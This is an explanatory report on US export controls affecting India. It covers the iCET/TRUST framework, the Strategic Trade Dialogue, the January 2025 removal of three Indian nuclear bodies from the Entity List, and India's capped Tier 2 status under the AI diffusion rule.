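# US export controls on India under iCET: the Strategic Trade Dialogue, the Entity List and the AI diffusion rule

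## US export controls on India and the Strategic Trade Dialogue of 2023

The US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) is a framework for cooperation between the two governments on technologies with both military and commercial value, including semiconductors, spacecraft, telecommunications equipment, quantum computers and artificial intelligence. The governments announced it in May 2022, and their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, launched it in Washington in January 2023. The two national security staffs ran it, with support from the US State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited President Donald Trump in February 2025, their joint statement introduced its current name, TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), which *TRUST and Tariffs* (Carnegie India, 2025)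 called "essentially a rebranded iCET".

Much of this cooperation needs permission under US export law, which India had long found hard to get. *Navigating Export Controls in U.S.-India Relations* (Dhruva Jaishankar, 2025) traces the difficulty to the 1970s and to American worries about India's nuclear weapons programme and its defence ties with the Soviet Union. The two sides came to iCET with different ideas of how much it should do about this. *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri and Bhandari, 2024) reports that senior Indian officials saw "getting exemptions and easing regulatory burdens" as a major objective, while American officials in May 2022 mentioned export controls only in passing. Chaudhuri and Bhandari work at Carnegie India and took part in many of the meetings they describe, so they are well informed but also rather invested in the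 result.

### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, along with some less sensitive military items. Most weapons fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Indian companies complain about both sets of rules, but BIS cannot change the ITAR.

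Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each a reason for control, such as national security, regional stability or missile technology. A chart shows which of those reasons require a licence for each country. An item that needs no licence under the chart can still need one because of the buyer or the use. For instance, an exporter can send an ordinary laptop to an Indian bank without a licence, but needs one if it knows that the laptop will help to design a missile. For some items, the destination alone is enough to require a licence. Chaudhuri and Bhandari note that infrared cameras built around certain detector arrays and some on-board systems for spacecraft still require one for India.

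A licence permits a particular transaction. The exporter applies, naming the item, the buyer and the end use, and BIS consults other departments before deciding. A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without applying, provided the exporter meets the published conditions. The exporter bears the risk of misjudging those conditions.

The Entity List names foreign companies, laboratories and other organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them even items that would not otherwise require one, and licence exceptions ordinarily do not apply.

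The exception that matters most for India is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which BIS created for trusted countries. India moved to STA-1, the higher of its two levels, on 30 July 2018, according to *India-US Bilateral Relations* by India's Ministry of External Affairs. In the regulations, STA-1 corresponds to Country Group A:5, which has about three dozen members, most of them US allies, though India is not one. Countries in the next group, A:6, can receive a narrower range of goods under the exception. Even for A:5 countries, STA does not cover items that BIS controls for missile technology reasons or override the Entity List, and the exporter must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping.

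### How much trade the controls affected

By the time of iCET, US export controls affected far less trade with India than they once had. Bhandari (2024), in *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls*, reports that the share of US exports to India needing a licence fell from 25 per cent in 1999 to 0.1 per cent in 2008. The average time to process an application fell from 52 days in 2003 to 33 in 2007, in line with the times for Israel, France and the United Kingdom. Bhandari credits the two countries' 2005 civil nuclear agreement. That probably gives the agreement too much credit, because American sanctions were in force in 1999, the year after India's nuclear tests, and Washington had lifted most of them by 2000.

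Bhandari's figures for 2022 come from BIS's own data, which exclude arms sales under the ITAR. The shares in the last column are calculated from the dollar amounts.

| US trade with India, 2022 | Value | Share of US goods exports to India |
|---|---|---|
| All goods exports | $47.2 billion | 100% |
| Applications that BIS reviewed | $1.4 billion | about 3% |
| Shipped under a licence exception | $444.2 million | 0.9% |
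| Shipped under a BIS licence | $187.4 million | 0.4% |
| Shipped under STA-1 | about $7.7 million | 0.02% |

Bhandari gives the share for applications as 2.5 per cent, but $1.4 billion out of $47.2 billion is about 3 per cent. Only $187.4 million moved under licence, but BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest of the $1.4 billion, since a licence normally runs for four years and companies often ask for more than they end up shipping. STA is a licence exception, so the $7.7 million should be part of the $444.2 million, making up less than 2 per cent of it. Chaudhuri and Bhandari put other countries' use of STA at $1.3 billion.

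BIS reviews applications equal to 3 per cent of US–India trade and rarely denies them. Across all destinations, it receives more than 40,000 applications a year and denies between 500 and 800. Chaudhuri and Bhandari round the denial rate to 1 per cent, though their figures give between 1.25 and 2 per cent, and say the pattern for India is similar. One could conclude that export controls hardly matter to US–India trade, and Bhandari questions whether the two governments should spend their time on such a small share of it.

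Yet Bhandari finds it equally plausible that licensed trade is low because companies expect a refusal and never apply. This would explain the low rate of denials just as well, because the applications most likely to be refused would be missing from the licensing data. Indian officials lent some support to this explanation when they told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that the paperwork puts companies off. An application under the ITAR can run to 800 pages, and start-ups, unlike large firms, can't hand the work to lawyers in Washington.

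The STA-1 figure is the most puzzling. Exporters can use the exception without applying, so fear of refusal cannot explain why they ship so little under it. Perhaps they do not know about it or find its conditions a nuisance, or perhaps Indian buyers want few of the goods it covers. Chaudhuri and Bhandari say only that the number "needs to be understood better". The explanation matters because workshops can inform exporters who do not know about the exception, but simplifying its conditions would require a rule change, and a lack of demand would not be an export control problem.

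The dollar value of trade is also not a very good measure of what is at stake. Waiting for one controlled sensor can delay a satellite by months, and the sensor's price doesn't reflect the harm caused by the delay. The data are consistent with either a small problem or a large one that is mostly invisible, and both governments chose to treat it as worth their attention.

### The dialogue and its meetings

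India and the United States announced the Strategic Trade Dialogue on 10 March 2023, when US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo met India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, in New Delhi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement of India-U.S. Commercial Dialogue* (2023), the dialogue would address export controls, find ways to increase high-technology commerce and ease the transfer of technology. India's foreign secretary, the most senior civil servant in the Ministry of External Affairs, would lead for India, and the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would lead for the United States.

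That choice of leaders was a substantial part of what was new about the dialogue. The national security advisers led iCET, and they can press other departments but do not issue licences. The dialogue brought the head of the US licensing agency together with an Indian official senior enough to speak for the government. Chaudhuri and Bhandari count it among the most consequential results of iCET, partly because it gave the subject a permanent place in both bureaucracies. They say that most American export control officials had previously focused on China and Russia, and the National Security Council had to nudge them towards India.

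The practical work started in April 2023, before the dialogue had met, when Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export administration, took a team to Bengaluru and explained the rules to about fifty Indian companies. Some officials and researchers also attended.

The first meeting took place in Washington on 6 June 2023. Foreign Secretary Vinay Kwatra led the Indian side, and Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, co-led the American side with Victoria Nuland of the State Department. The fullest official account is the Indian Embassy in Washington's *Launch of India-US Strategic Trade Dialogue* (2023). The two delegations reviewed each other's export control regulations and their cooperation in the multilateral groups where governments coordinate such controls. They agreed to share best practices, hold workshops for companies and universities, and set up a monitoring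 group that would meet regularly to review progress. They announced no changes to licence requirements. Two weeks later Modi and President Joe Biden welcomed the dialogue and told their officials to work regularly on the same subjects.

The monitoring group met in New Delhi on 7 December 2023, with Kendler leading for the United States and Muanpuii Saiawi, a joint secretary in the foreign ministry, for India. Bangladesh Post's *India-US Strategic Trade Dialogue* (2023), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that the officials discussed export controls, high-technology commerce and technology transfer, the same subjects as the mandate of the previous March. More than a hundred Indian companies and officials attended another round of workshops that month, this time with export control staff from the Defense and State Departments as well as BIS.

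Sullivan and Doval held the second iCET meeting in June 2024, and the White House fact sheet on it is more pointed than the earlier documents. They committed to "concrete action in the coming months" on long-standing barriers to strategic trade, including in commercial and civil space, and left the remaining barriers to the Strategic Trade Dialogue. They also resolved to stop sensitive technology from leaking to "countries of concern", which is the American condition for most easing of this kind. The only meeting of the dialogue they could cite was the one held in June 2023. By September 2024 the leaders were promising to "redouble" their efforts on export controls.

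Chaudhuri and Bhandari believe these efforts made licences easier to get. They report that some Indian entrepreneurs obtained licences in three to four months, where a year or more had been usual. The evidence is thin, because they do not say how many companies this covers or whether BIS or the State Department issued the licences. Even three months is longer than the 33-day average that Bhandari gives for 2007. The workshops plausibly shortened the stage before the application, when a small company is still working out which agency to approach and which form to use.

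### Changes that needed a rule or an act of Congress

A dialogue can explain and review regulations, and its members can argue for changes when they get home, but it cannot amend the rules. BIS has to work through other departments' objections and publish a rule to drop a licence requirement for India, widen an exception or take an organisation off the Entity List. Jaishankar writes that some American officials still raise India's relations with Russia and Iran, and its nuclear and missile programmes, even when the political leadership no longer does.

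Chaudhuri and Bhandari proposed changes that BIS could make without action by Congress. It could stop requiring licences for the spacecraft systems and infrared cameras mentioned above, since India already builds comparable equipment. It could also approve more Indian companies as validated end users, a status that lets a vetted buyer receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2024, GE India was the only company in India with that status, compared with ten entities in China.

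Bhandari notes that BIS had proposed amendments to STA that would end A:5 countries' eligibility for drone software, putting them on the same footing as A:6 countries for that software. The proposal was not aimed at India but would have affected it as an A:5 country. Bhandari therefore wanted the dialogue to cover rules in preparation as well as old grievances. This was good advice, because four months later BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which capped India's access to advanced AI chips.

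BIS had no power to grant the largest Indian request, a blanket waiver from the ITAR. Many Indian officials and executives wanted one, but US agencies made it clear to Chaudhuri and Bhandari in 2023 that this would not happen. The United States was then preparing an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, its partners in the AUKUS submarine agreement, and announced it in May 2024. Jaishankar suggests a smaller step, moving some items from the ITAR to the more flexible EAR, but adds that radical changes would involve Congress.

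High-performance computers were a clearer case of a barrier that only Congress could remove. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 requires government authorisation to export powerful computers to a list of countries, and BIS's regulations include India among them as a "Computer Tier 3" country. India has remained in this restricted group even though it has been in the top group for one licence exception since 2018. According to the findings in the U.S. Congress' *Technology Exports to India Act* (2023), a bill to change this, BIS has a general policy of approving national-security items for civil or military use in India, so long as they are not for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological activities. Yet, also according to the findings, BIS had issued only a few licences for these computers, and the president had no authority to take India off the list.

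Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Andy Barr, a Republican, introduced the bill on 8 September 2023, as Biden was travelling to India for the G20 summit. They said in a statement from the committee's Democrats that it removed the licence restrictions on sales of such computers to India. The text would have allowed a country to be removed from the list if the Defense, State and Commerce Departments recognised it as a "Major Defense Partner", a status that the United States gave India in 2016, but it would not have removed India automatically.

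Congress Docket's tracking page, *Technology Exports to India Act* (2023), lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Foreign Affairs Committee on the same day. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The administration was still pursuing the bill's aim in June 2024, and that month's fact sheet mentions continuing work with Congress to lower barriers to exports of high-performance computing and source code to India. A bipartisan group in the House, however, had introduced the ENFORCE Act in May 2024 to make it easier for any administration to control exports of AI models. Bhandari warned that the act had no exemption for the open-source models on which Indian AI companies rely.

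### The dialogue since 2024

There is no known record of a second full meeting of the Strategic Trade Dialogue, or of any meeting of its monitoring group after December 2023. The monitoring group could have met again without attracting much attention, as its New Delhi meeting nearly went unnoticed. It is less likely that the foreign secretary and the head of BIS held a formal session without either government mentioning it.

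The two sides have met in other settings. Vikram Misri, who succeeded Kwatra as foreign secretary, visited Washington in May 2025 and met Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS. India's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had discussed streamlining the ITAR and export control regulations and had agreed to hold the next Strategic Trade Dialogue "at the earliest opportunity", in the words of StratNews Global's *Vikram Misri Discusses Joint Military Exercises, Financial Ties With US Officials* (2025). After the two men met again in April 2026, the ministry's spokesman spoke of "exchanging views on emerging export control frameworks". The Tribune's *FS Misri, US Bureau of Industry and Security officials discuss boosting bilateral trade* does not mention the dialogue.

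The wider relationship had soured in the meantime over tariffs and Trump's claim to have mediated an end to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. *The U.S.-India Trade Deal*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes several other US–India forums as in "limbo" and argues that TRUST has lacked active senior leadership over the past year, resulting in "damaging surprises to the Indian side". Contact on technology continued, but through whichever official was handling the current problem. For example, when India sought assurances in June 2026 that it would not suddenly lose access to American AI models, the senior American in the talks was Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026).

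In July 2025, Jaishankar had already proposed a regular point of contact between the two countries' agencies, so that each would tell the other about new restrictions in good time. *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, a June 2026 paper by Jaishankar and Bean of ORF America, a think tank in Washington, went further and called for the "resurrection" of a bilateral high-technology dialogue. This dialogue would cover export controls, digital trade, cybersecurity notifications and India's own barriers, including import approvals for computing hardware that can last four or five months. It would also need many more participants. The US side would include the State and Commerce Departments, the White House and the US cybersecurity agency, with the Department of War joining for some issues. The Indian side would include a selection of ministries and the Prime Minister's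 Office.

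## The removal of three Indian nuclear bodies from the Entity List in January 2025

In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the Entity List, so American companies no longer needed a licence to send them ordinary goods. The Strategic Trade Dialogue could recommend such a change but not carry it out. All three organisations belong to India's Department of Atomic Energy, which does both civilian and military work.

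The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, at Trombay in Mumbai, is India's main nuclear laboratory. Its scientists helped develop the country's nuclear weapons and also do civilian research in energy, medicine and agriculture. The Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Centre, at Kalpakkam near Chennai, develops fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. Indian Rare Earths, a state-owned company now called IREL, processes beach sands into rare earths, thorium and other minerals.

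### The listings of 1997 and the sanctions of 1998

The Commerce Department created the Entity List in February 1997, more than five years after the Soviet Union collapsed. It added the Bhabha and Indira Gandhi centres on 30 June 1997 through *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002. A second notice on the same day added Indian Rare Earths. Some press reports wrongly describe the restrictions on these three bodies as Cold War measures. Others, such as ThePrint's *US lifts curbs on BARC & 2 other Indian nuclear entities*, wrongly trace them to India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which took place ten months after the listings.

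The Commerce Department listed the three Indian bodies over weapons proliferation, according to Odessey's 1997 report for the US Information Agency, *Sites in 5 Countries Identified with Weapons Proliferation*. It listed laboratories in Russia, China, Pakistan and Israel at the same time. Since 1991, American exporters had needed a licence for goods they knew would go into Indian nuclear or missile work, but they had to identify the buyers doing such work themselves. Officials had argued for years about whether to name these buyers publicly. The State Department worried about offending their governments, and the intelligence agencies worried about exposing their sources.

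In response to the tests, the US government began refusing licences in June 1998 for nuclear and missile items to any buyer in India, with narrow exceptions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998) added this policy to the regulations that November. The bureau also adopted a presumption that it would refuse licences for all other items going to the three nuclear bodies. It greatly expanded the Entity List, adding not only weapons laboratories but also a food research laboratory and a factory making military clothing. Congress thought this too broad, and the bureau removed 51 Indian organisations from the list in March 2000.

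President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions in September 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001) then removed most of the other Indian names from the Entity List but kept the three nuclear bodies. For the next 23 years, selling them any item under the EAR required a licence. The bureau would presume approval for "EAR99" items, ordinary goods that are not on its control list, and would decide case by case on items that are. The restriction that BIS lifted in 2025 was therefore a good deal milder than the one imposed after the tests.

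### Removals before and after the civil nuclear agreement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) resumed the removals before the civil nuclear agreement of 2005–2008, taking the headquarters of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) off the Entity List in September 2004. BIS's *India* (2004) describes this as part of Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a programme in which both governments made concessions in stages. BIS also stopped requiring licences for ordinary goods going to seven ISRO units that stayed on the list.

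On 18 July 2005, Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the completion of this programme and their intention to cooperate on civilian nuclear power. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed three more ISRO units and three pairs of reactors, at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Kudankulam, from the Entity List. It also dropped the licence requirement for nuclear-related items that only the United States controlled. BIS's *Removal of License Requirements for Exports and Reexports to India* (2005) estimates that the two steps would save exporters 150 to 200 licence applications a year.

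The nuclear agreement was not completed until 2008. India agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian reactors, an arrangement known as safeguards. In exchange, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. American companies could then sell India reactors and fuel, subject to US licences. The agreement did not remove any organisation from the Entity List, but BIS still uses its distinction between inspected and uninspected facilities. The reactors removed from the list in 2005 were all under safeguards or due to come under them.

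In January 2011, BIS removed the last nine defence and space organisations from the Entity List, including four ISRO units and four defence laboratories (Federal Register, 2011). It also took India out of the country groups for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons concerns. The Department of Atomic Energy's organisations stayed on the list.

The procedure for removals may explain part of the further 14-year wait. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations are on the Entity List. It can add one by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Any one department could therefore keep the three bodies listed, and the Bhabha centre's part in the weapons programme was an obvious reason to do so.

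### The January 2025 notice

Jake Sullivan announced the removal in New Delhi on 6 January 2025, on his last visit as national security adviser. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2025) says he also briefed Indian officials on changes to US missile export policy, which were meant to help commercial space cooperation. In a speech at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, he promised that the "formal paperwork will be done soon", as Bloomberg's *US, India Make Progress on Civil Nuclear Deal, Sullivan Says* (2025) reported. BIS announced on 15 January that it had removed the three bodies after an interagency review, and the change took effect the next day.

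The notice in the Federal Register (2025) edits a single existing entry for India. That entry had named the three bodies alongside several kinds of nuclear facility. BIS deleted the three names and kept the facilities:

- nuclear reactors that are not under IAEA safeguards, except Kudankulam 1 and 2;
- plants that reprocess or enrich nuclear fuel;
- plants that produce heavy water, and the ammonia plants beside them.

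Some of these facilities share a site with the laboratories that BIS delisted. The 1998 list included the Dhruva reactor and a plutonium reprocessing plant at the Bhabha centre, and two breeder reactors at the Indira Gandhi centre. India keeps Dhruva and the breeder reactors outside safeguards. An American company can now send ordinary laboratory supplies to a chemist at the Bhabha centre without a licence, but still needs one to send the same supplies to the Dhruva reactor.

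BIS justified the removal by its expected benefits, which were easier joint energy research and more secure supplies of critical minerals. It also cited a commitment by the two countries' leaders. BIS did not find that the three bodies had given up military work, and it reminded readers in the notice that India has openly tested nuclear weapons. This reasoning fits somewhat awkwardly with the purpose of the Entity List, but BIS had other rules to deal with the risk.

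The argument about minerals also needs qualification, because the Entity List restricts what Americans send to an organisation, not what they buy from it. The listing had never stopped an American manufacturer from buying rare earths from IREL. Removal from the list made it easier to send IREL equipment, software and technical knowledge, which could eventually help it produce more.

In the same notice, BIS added 11 Chinese companies to the list. It accused ten of them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Seven of those ten have Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, in their names. The eleventh was developing lithography equipment for making advanced chips. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, presented the additions as a penalty for helping China's military and the removals as an incentive to work with the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and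 Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025). The removals came in the same week as the AI diffusion rule, which limited India's access to AI chips.

### Selling an instrument to the Bhabha centre

Suppose the Bhabha centre orders a microscope from an American company for clean energy research. The microscope is an EAR99 item, so the company could send it to most Indian buyers without a licence. Before 16 January 2025, it would have had to apply for one to supply the centre, because the centre was on the Entity List. BIS would probably have approved the sale, but the company would have had to prepare the application, and both sides would have had to wait. Now the company can ship the microscope without a licence, unless it knows or has reason to know that the centre will put it to a prohibited use.

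The answer is different for a mass spectrometer precise enough to tell uranium isotopes apart. BIS controls such instruments for nuclear nonproliferation reasons and requires a licence to send them to any buyer in India, so the delisting does not remove that requirement. But the company can now use licence exception STA instead if the instrument and the sale meet its conditions.

The prohibited uses in section 744.2 of the EAR are work on nuclear explosives, nuclear work outside safeguards, and certain fuel-cycle activities such as enrichment, some of which are covered even under safeguards. The section applies to all buyers in India, whether or not they are on the Entity List, and to every item subject to the EAR, including an ordinary microscope.

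The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for India De-Listing Entity List Rule* (2025) addresses how a seller to the Bhabha centre can rule out such uses. In its example, an exporter knows that the centre is "a nuclear explosives facility" and has an order from it for a clean-energy item. BIS says the exporter can sell an EAR99 item without a licence. Whether a licence is needed depends on how the centre will use that particular item, and a signed certificate from the centre is enough unless the exporter has other reason for suspicion.

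| What the company supplies to the Bhabha centre | Before 16 January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instrument for civilian research | BIS licence, with approval presumed | No licence |
| Control-list instrument that other Indian buyers can receive without a licence | BIS licence, decided case by case | No licence |
| Control-list instrument that needs a licence for all of India | BIS licence, decided case by case | BIS licence, unless STA or another exception applies |
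| Any instrument for a use prohibited by section 744.2 | BIS licence | BIS licence |
| Any instrument for an unsafeguarded reactor or a reprocessing plant | BIS licence | BIS licence |
| Reactor designs or help in developing a reactor | Energy Department authorisation | Energy Department authorisation |

The last row falls under Part 810, a separate set of rules through which the Energy Department controls nuclear technology and assistance. A microscope does not come under these rules. But if the company's engineers also helped the centre design a reactor, they would need the Energy Department's permission, which BIS cannot give.

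Before the delisting, officials with access to intelligence considered each sale to the centre. Now the exporter must judge the end use itself, and it can face penalties if it ignores warning signs. A large supplier with its own export lawyers will probably manage this without much trouble. A smaller one may decide that selling to a weapons laboratory isn't worth the risk, or it may ask BIS for guidance, which takes up some of the time the delisting was supposed to save.

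### Nuclear trade since the delisting

It is hard to tell how much trade the listing had prevented. BIS did not name any sale or research project that was waiting for the removal, and public trade statistics do not identify individual buyers. In the notice, BIS wrote that it expected no change in the paperwork burden, whereas in 2005 it had forecast a saving of 150 to 200 applications a year. This is only weak evidence of a small effect, since the wording is fairly standard and the notice also imposed new licence requirements on the Chinese companies.

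The most plausible gains are in research equipment, spare parts and the exchange of technical data. Sending controlled technical data abroad counts as an export, so an American scientist working with one of the three bodies could have needed a licence to share it. But scientists could always share published research, because the EAR do not cover it.

Reactor sales, the original promise of the civil nuclear agreement, depended mostly on factors other than the delisting. According to World Nuclear News' *USA to end restrictions on India's nuclear entities*, India had earmarked Kovvada, in Andhra Pradesh, for six American-designed AP1000 reactors by 2016, but the parties had still not settled the contracts. The buyer would be the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, which the US government had already removed from the Entity List in 2001.

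A bigger obstacle was India's 2010 law on nuclear accidents, which made a plant's operator liable for damage but let it seek compensation from a supplier whose equipment was defective. AJOT's *US to end restrictions on Indian nuclear entities to boost energy ties* (2025) contrasts this with the international norm, under which the operator bears the cost. India agreed in 2015 to set up an insurance pool to limit suppliers' exposure, but this did not lead to the AP1000 contracts. In July 2025, six months after the delisting, Jaishankar still thought that more civilian nuclear commerce would require changes to Indian legislation.

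India's parliament passed the SHANTI Act in December 2025. The act removed nuclear plant operators' automatic right to claim against suppliers for defective equipment, though an operator and supplier can still write such a right into their contract. It also allowed private companies to operate nuclear plants. American reactor makers had wanted the liability change for fifteen years, and it probably improved the prospects of a reactor sale more than the January 2025 Entity List removals did.

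The clearest American step towards nuclear trade with India in 2025 also came from outside BIS. On 26 March the Energy Department authorised Holtec, a New Jersey company, to transfer its small modular reactor technology to three Indian companies: its subsidiary Holtec Asia, Larsen & Toubro and Tata Consulting Engineers. None of the three was on the Entity List in January 2025, so the removals were not a legal condition for the authorisation, and Holtec would have needed it even if BIS had left the list unchanged. Both decisions may still have come from the same political push.

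### Indian companies sanctioned over Russia

The US government was restricting some private Indian companies while it eased controls on India's nuclear laboratories. On 30 October 2024, eleven weeks before the delisting, the State and Treasury Departments sanctioned 19 Indian companies and two Indian citizens as part of a large action against suppliers to Russia's war effort. These sanctions are separate from the Entity List and generally harsher, because they freeze any US assets the targets hold and bar Americans from almost all dealings with them. An exporter with a new Indian customer has to check the Treasury's sanctions list as well as the Entity List.

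## India's place in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week after Jake Sullivan announced the delisting of India's nuclear bodies, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips India could buy. It required a licence to export such chips to any country, with a broad exception for close allies. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration announced days earlier that it would withdraw the rule, so BIS never enforced the cap on India.

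The chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors used in AI data centres, most of them designed by Nvidia. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Sullivan said the aim was to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI models in the United States and closely allied countries, while spreading American AI abroad. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, traces the rule to worries about China. US officials suspected that Chinese organisations were renting American chips in other countries' data centres, or building data centres there through shell companies.

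The rule sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. India was in Tier 2, which covered every country not in Tier 1 or Tier 3. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could import unlimited quantities of chips into them. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS would refuse export licenses by default.

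### A new licence requirement

Before the rule, an American exporter needed no licence to send AI chips to an ordinary Indian buyer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had extended the licence requirement for these chips beyond China to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes. Countries that were also in A:5 or A:6 were exempt. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which lists the groups, puts India in none of these three D groups. India was also in A:5, the STA-1 group, so it would have been exempt anyway. An exporter still needed a licence if, for example, the buyer was on the Entity List or had a Chinese parent company.

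BIS imposed a new licence requirement on India, which had held STA-1 status for more than six years. It drew up a new list of countries to trust with AI chips instead of using A:5. The new list was shorter and left out about twenty A:5 members, including India, Poland and Switzerland, but it included Taiwan, which was only in A:6.

The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the licence-free treatment of small orders "an improvement over the status quo". It was an improvement for buyers in the United Arab Emirates, who had needed licences since 2023, but not for Indian buyers, who had not needed a licence for an order of any size.

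### How BIS measured the cap

A cap on the number of chips would have treated old and new chips alike, so BIS set it in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the formula for a single chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The 2 is there because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes results at different lengths roughly comparable.

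Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP. Dividing the cap by the H100's TPP gives about 49,900 chips, which is the source of the widely reported figure of 50,000.

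Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Sahu and Rao (2025) estimate in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* that 43,500 of Nvidia's B200 chips equal 100,000 H100s. On that basis, India could have imported about 21,700 B200s. An executive at an American semiconductor firm put the limit at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips, according to Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*.

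The rule set India's cap at a cumulative 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Some Indian press reports gave the cap as 50,000 chips annually, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also describes it as "per year", but the 50,000 chips were the total for all three years. Chips that had reached India before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and BIS set no figure for the years after 2027.

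### The routes into India

Not all chips for India would have counted towards the cap. The H100 equivalents in the table are the TPP limits divided by 15,832.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Counts towards India's cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for 2025–2027 | about 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, after assurances from the Indian government | up to 1,580 million for 2025–2027 | up to about 99,800 | Yes |
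| National validated end user | 1,582.5 million per company by the end of 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | about 100,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's AI computing worldwide | depends on the company | No |

Small orders needed no licence. The White House expected most orders to qualify, especially those from universities and medical institutions. The buyer had to buy directly, not through a distributor, and certify that it was within its yearly limit. All the subsidiaries of one parent company shared a single limit. Chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, could go to India under a separate exception.

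For a larger order, the exporter had to apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would presume approval until its licences for India reached the cap, then refuse further applications. Sahu and Rao point out that this made the cap first come, first served, so a few big buyers could have used it up. The licences would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four.

India could have had its cap as much as doubled if its government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. The White House wanted such agreements to bring a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policies closer to those of the United States. The official list of countries with assurances, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), was empty in July 2025, so it seems no government had reached an agreement by then.

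An Indian company planning a big data centre would have needed to become a national validated end user. Each such company would have had its own limit of 320,000 chips, so several could have operated in India at once. Hsiao, in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, mistakenly gives that figure as the limit for a whole Tier 2 country.

The conditions were demanding. The company's data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The company also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, give BIS a list of its customers and report its chip holdings twice a year. BIS left it unclear whether the Indian government had to be involved. Under one passage of the rule, BIS "may" seek government assurances before approving a company, but under another,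 an arrangement between the two governments is a condition of eligibility. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that BIS would approve any company without such an arrangement, given how much computing power was at stake.

American cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google could apply to become universal validated end users and then build in most countries without further licences. Each company had to keep at least half of its own total AI computing in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter of it outside Tier 1 and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country, such as India. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 in India, but three countries at the 7 per cent limit would have used up most of the quarter, so India would have had to compete with countries like Malaysia and the Emirates.

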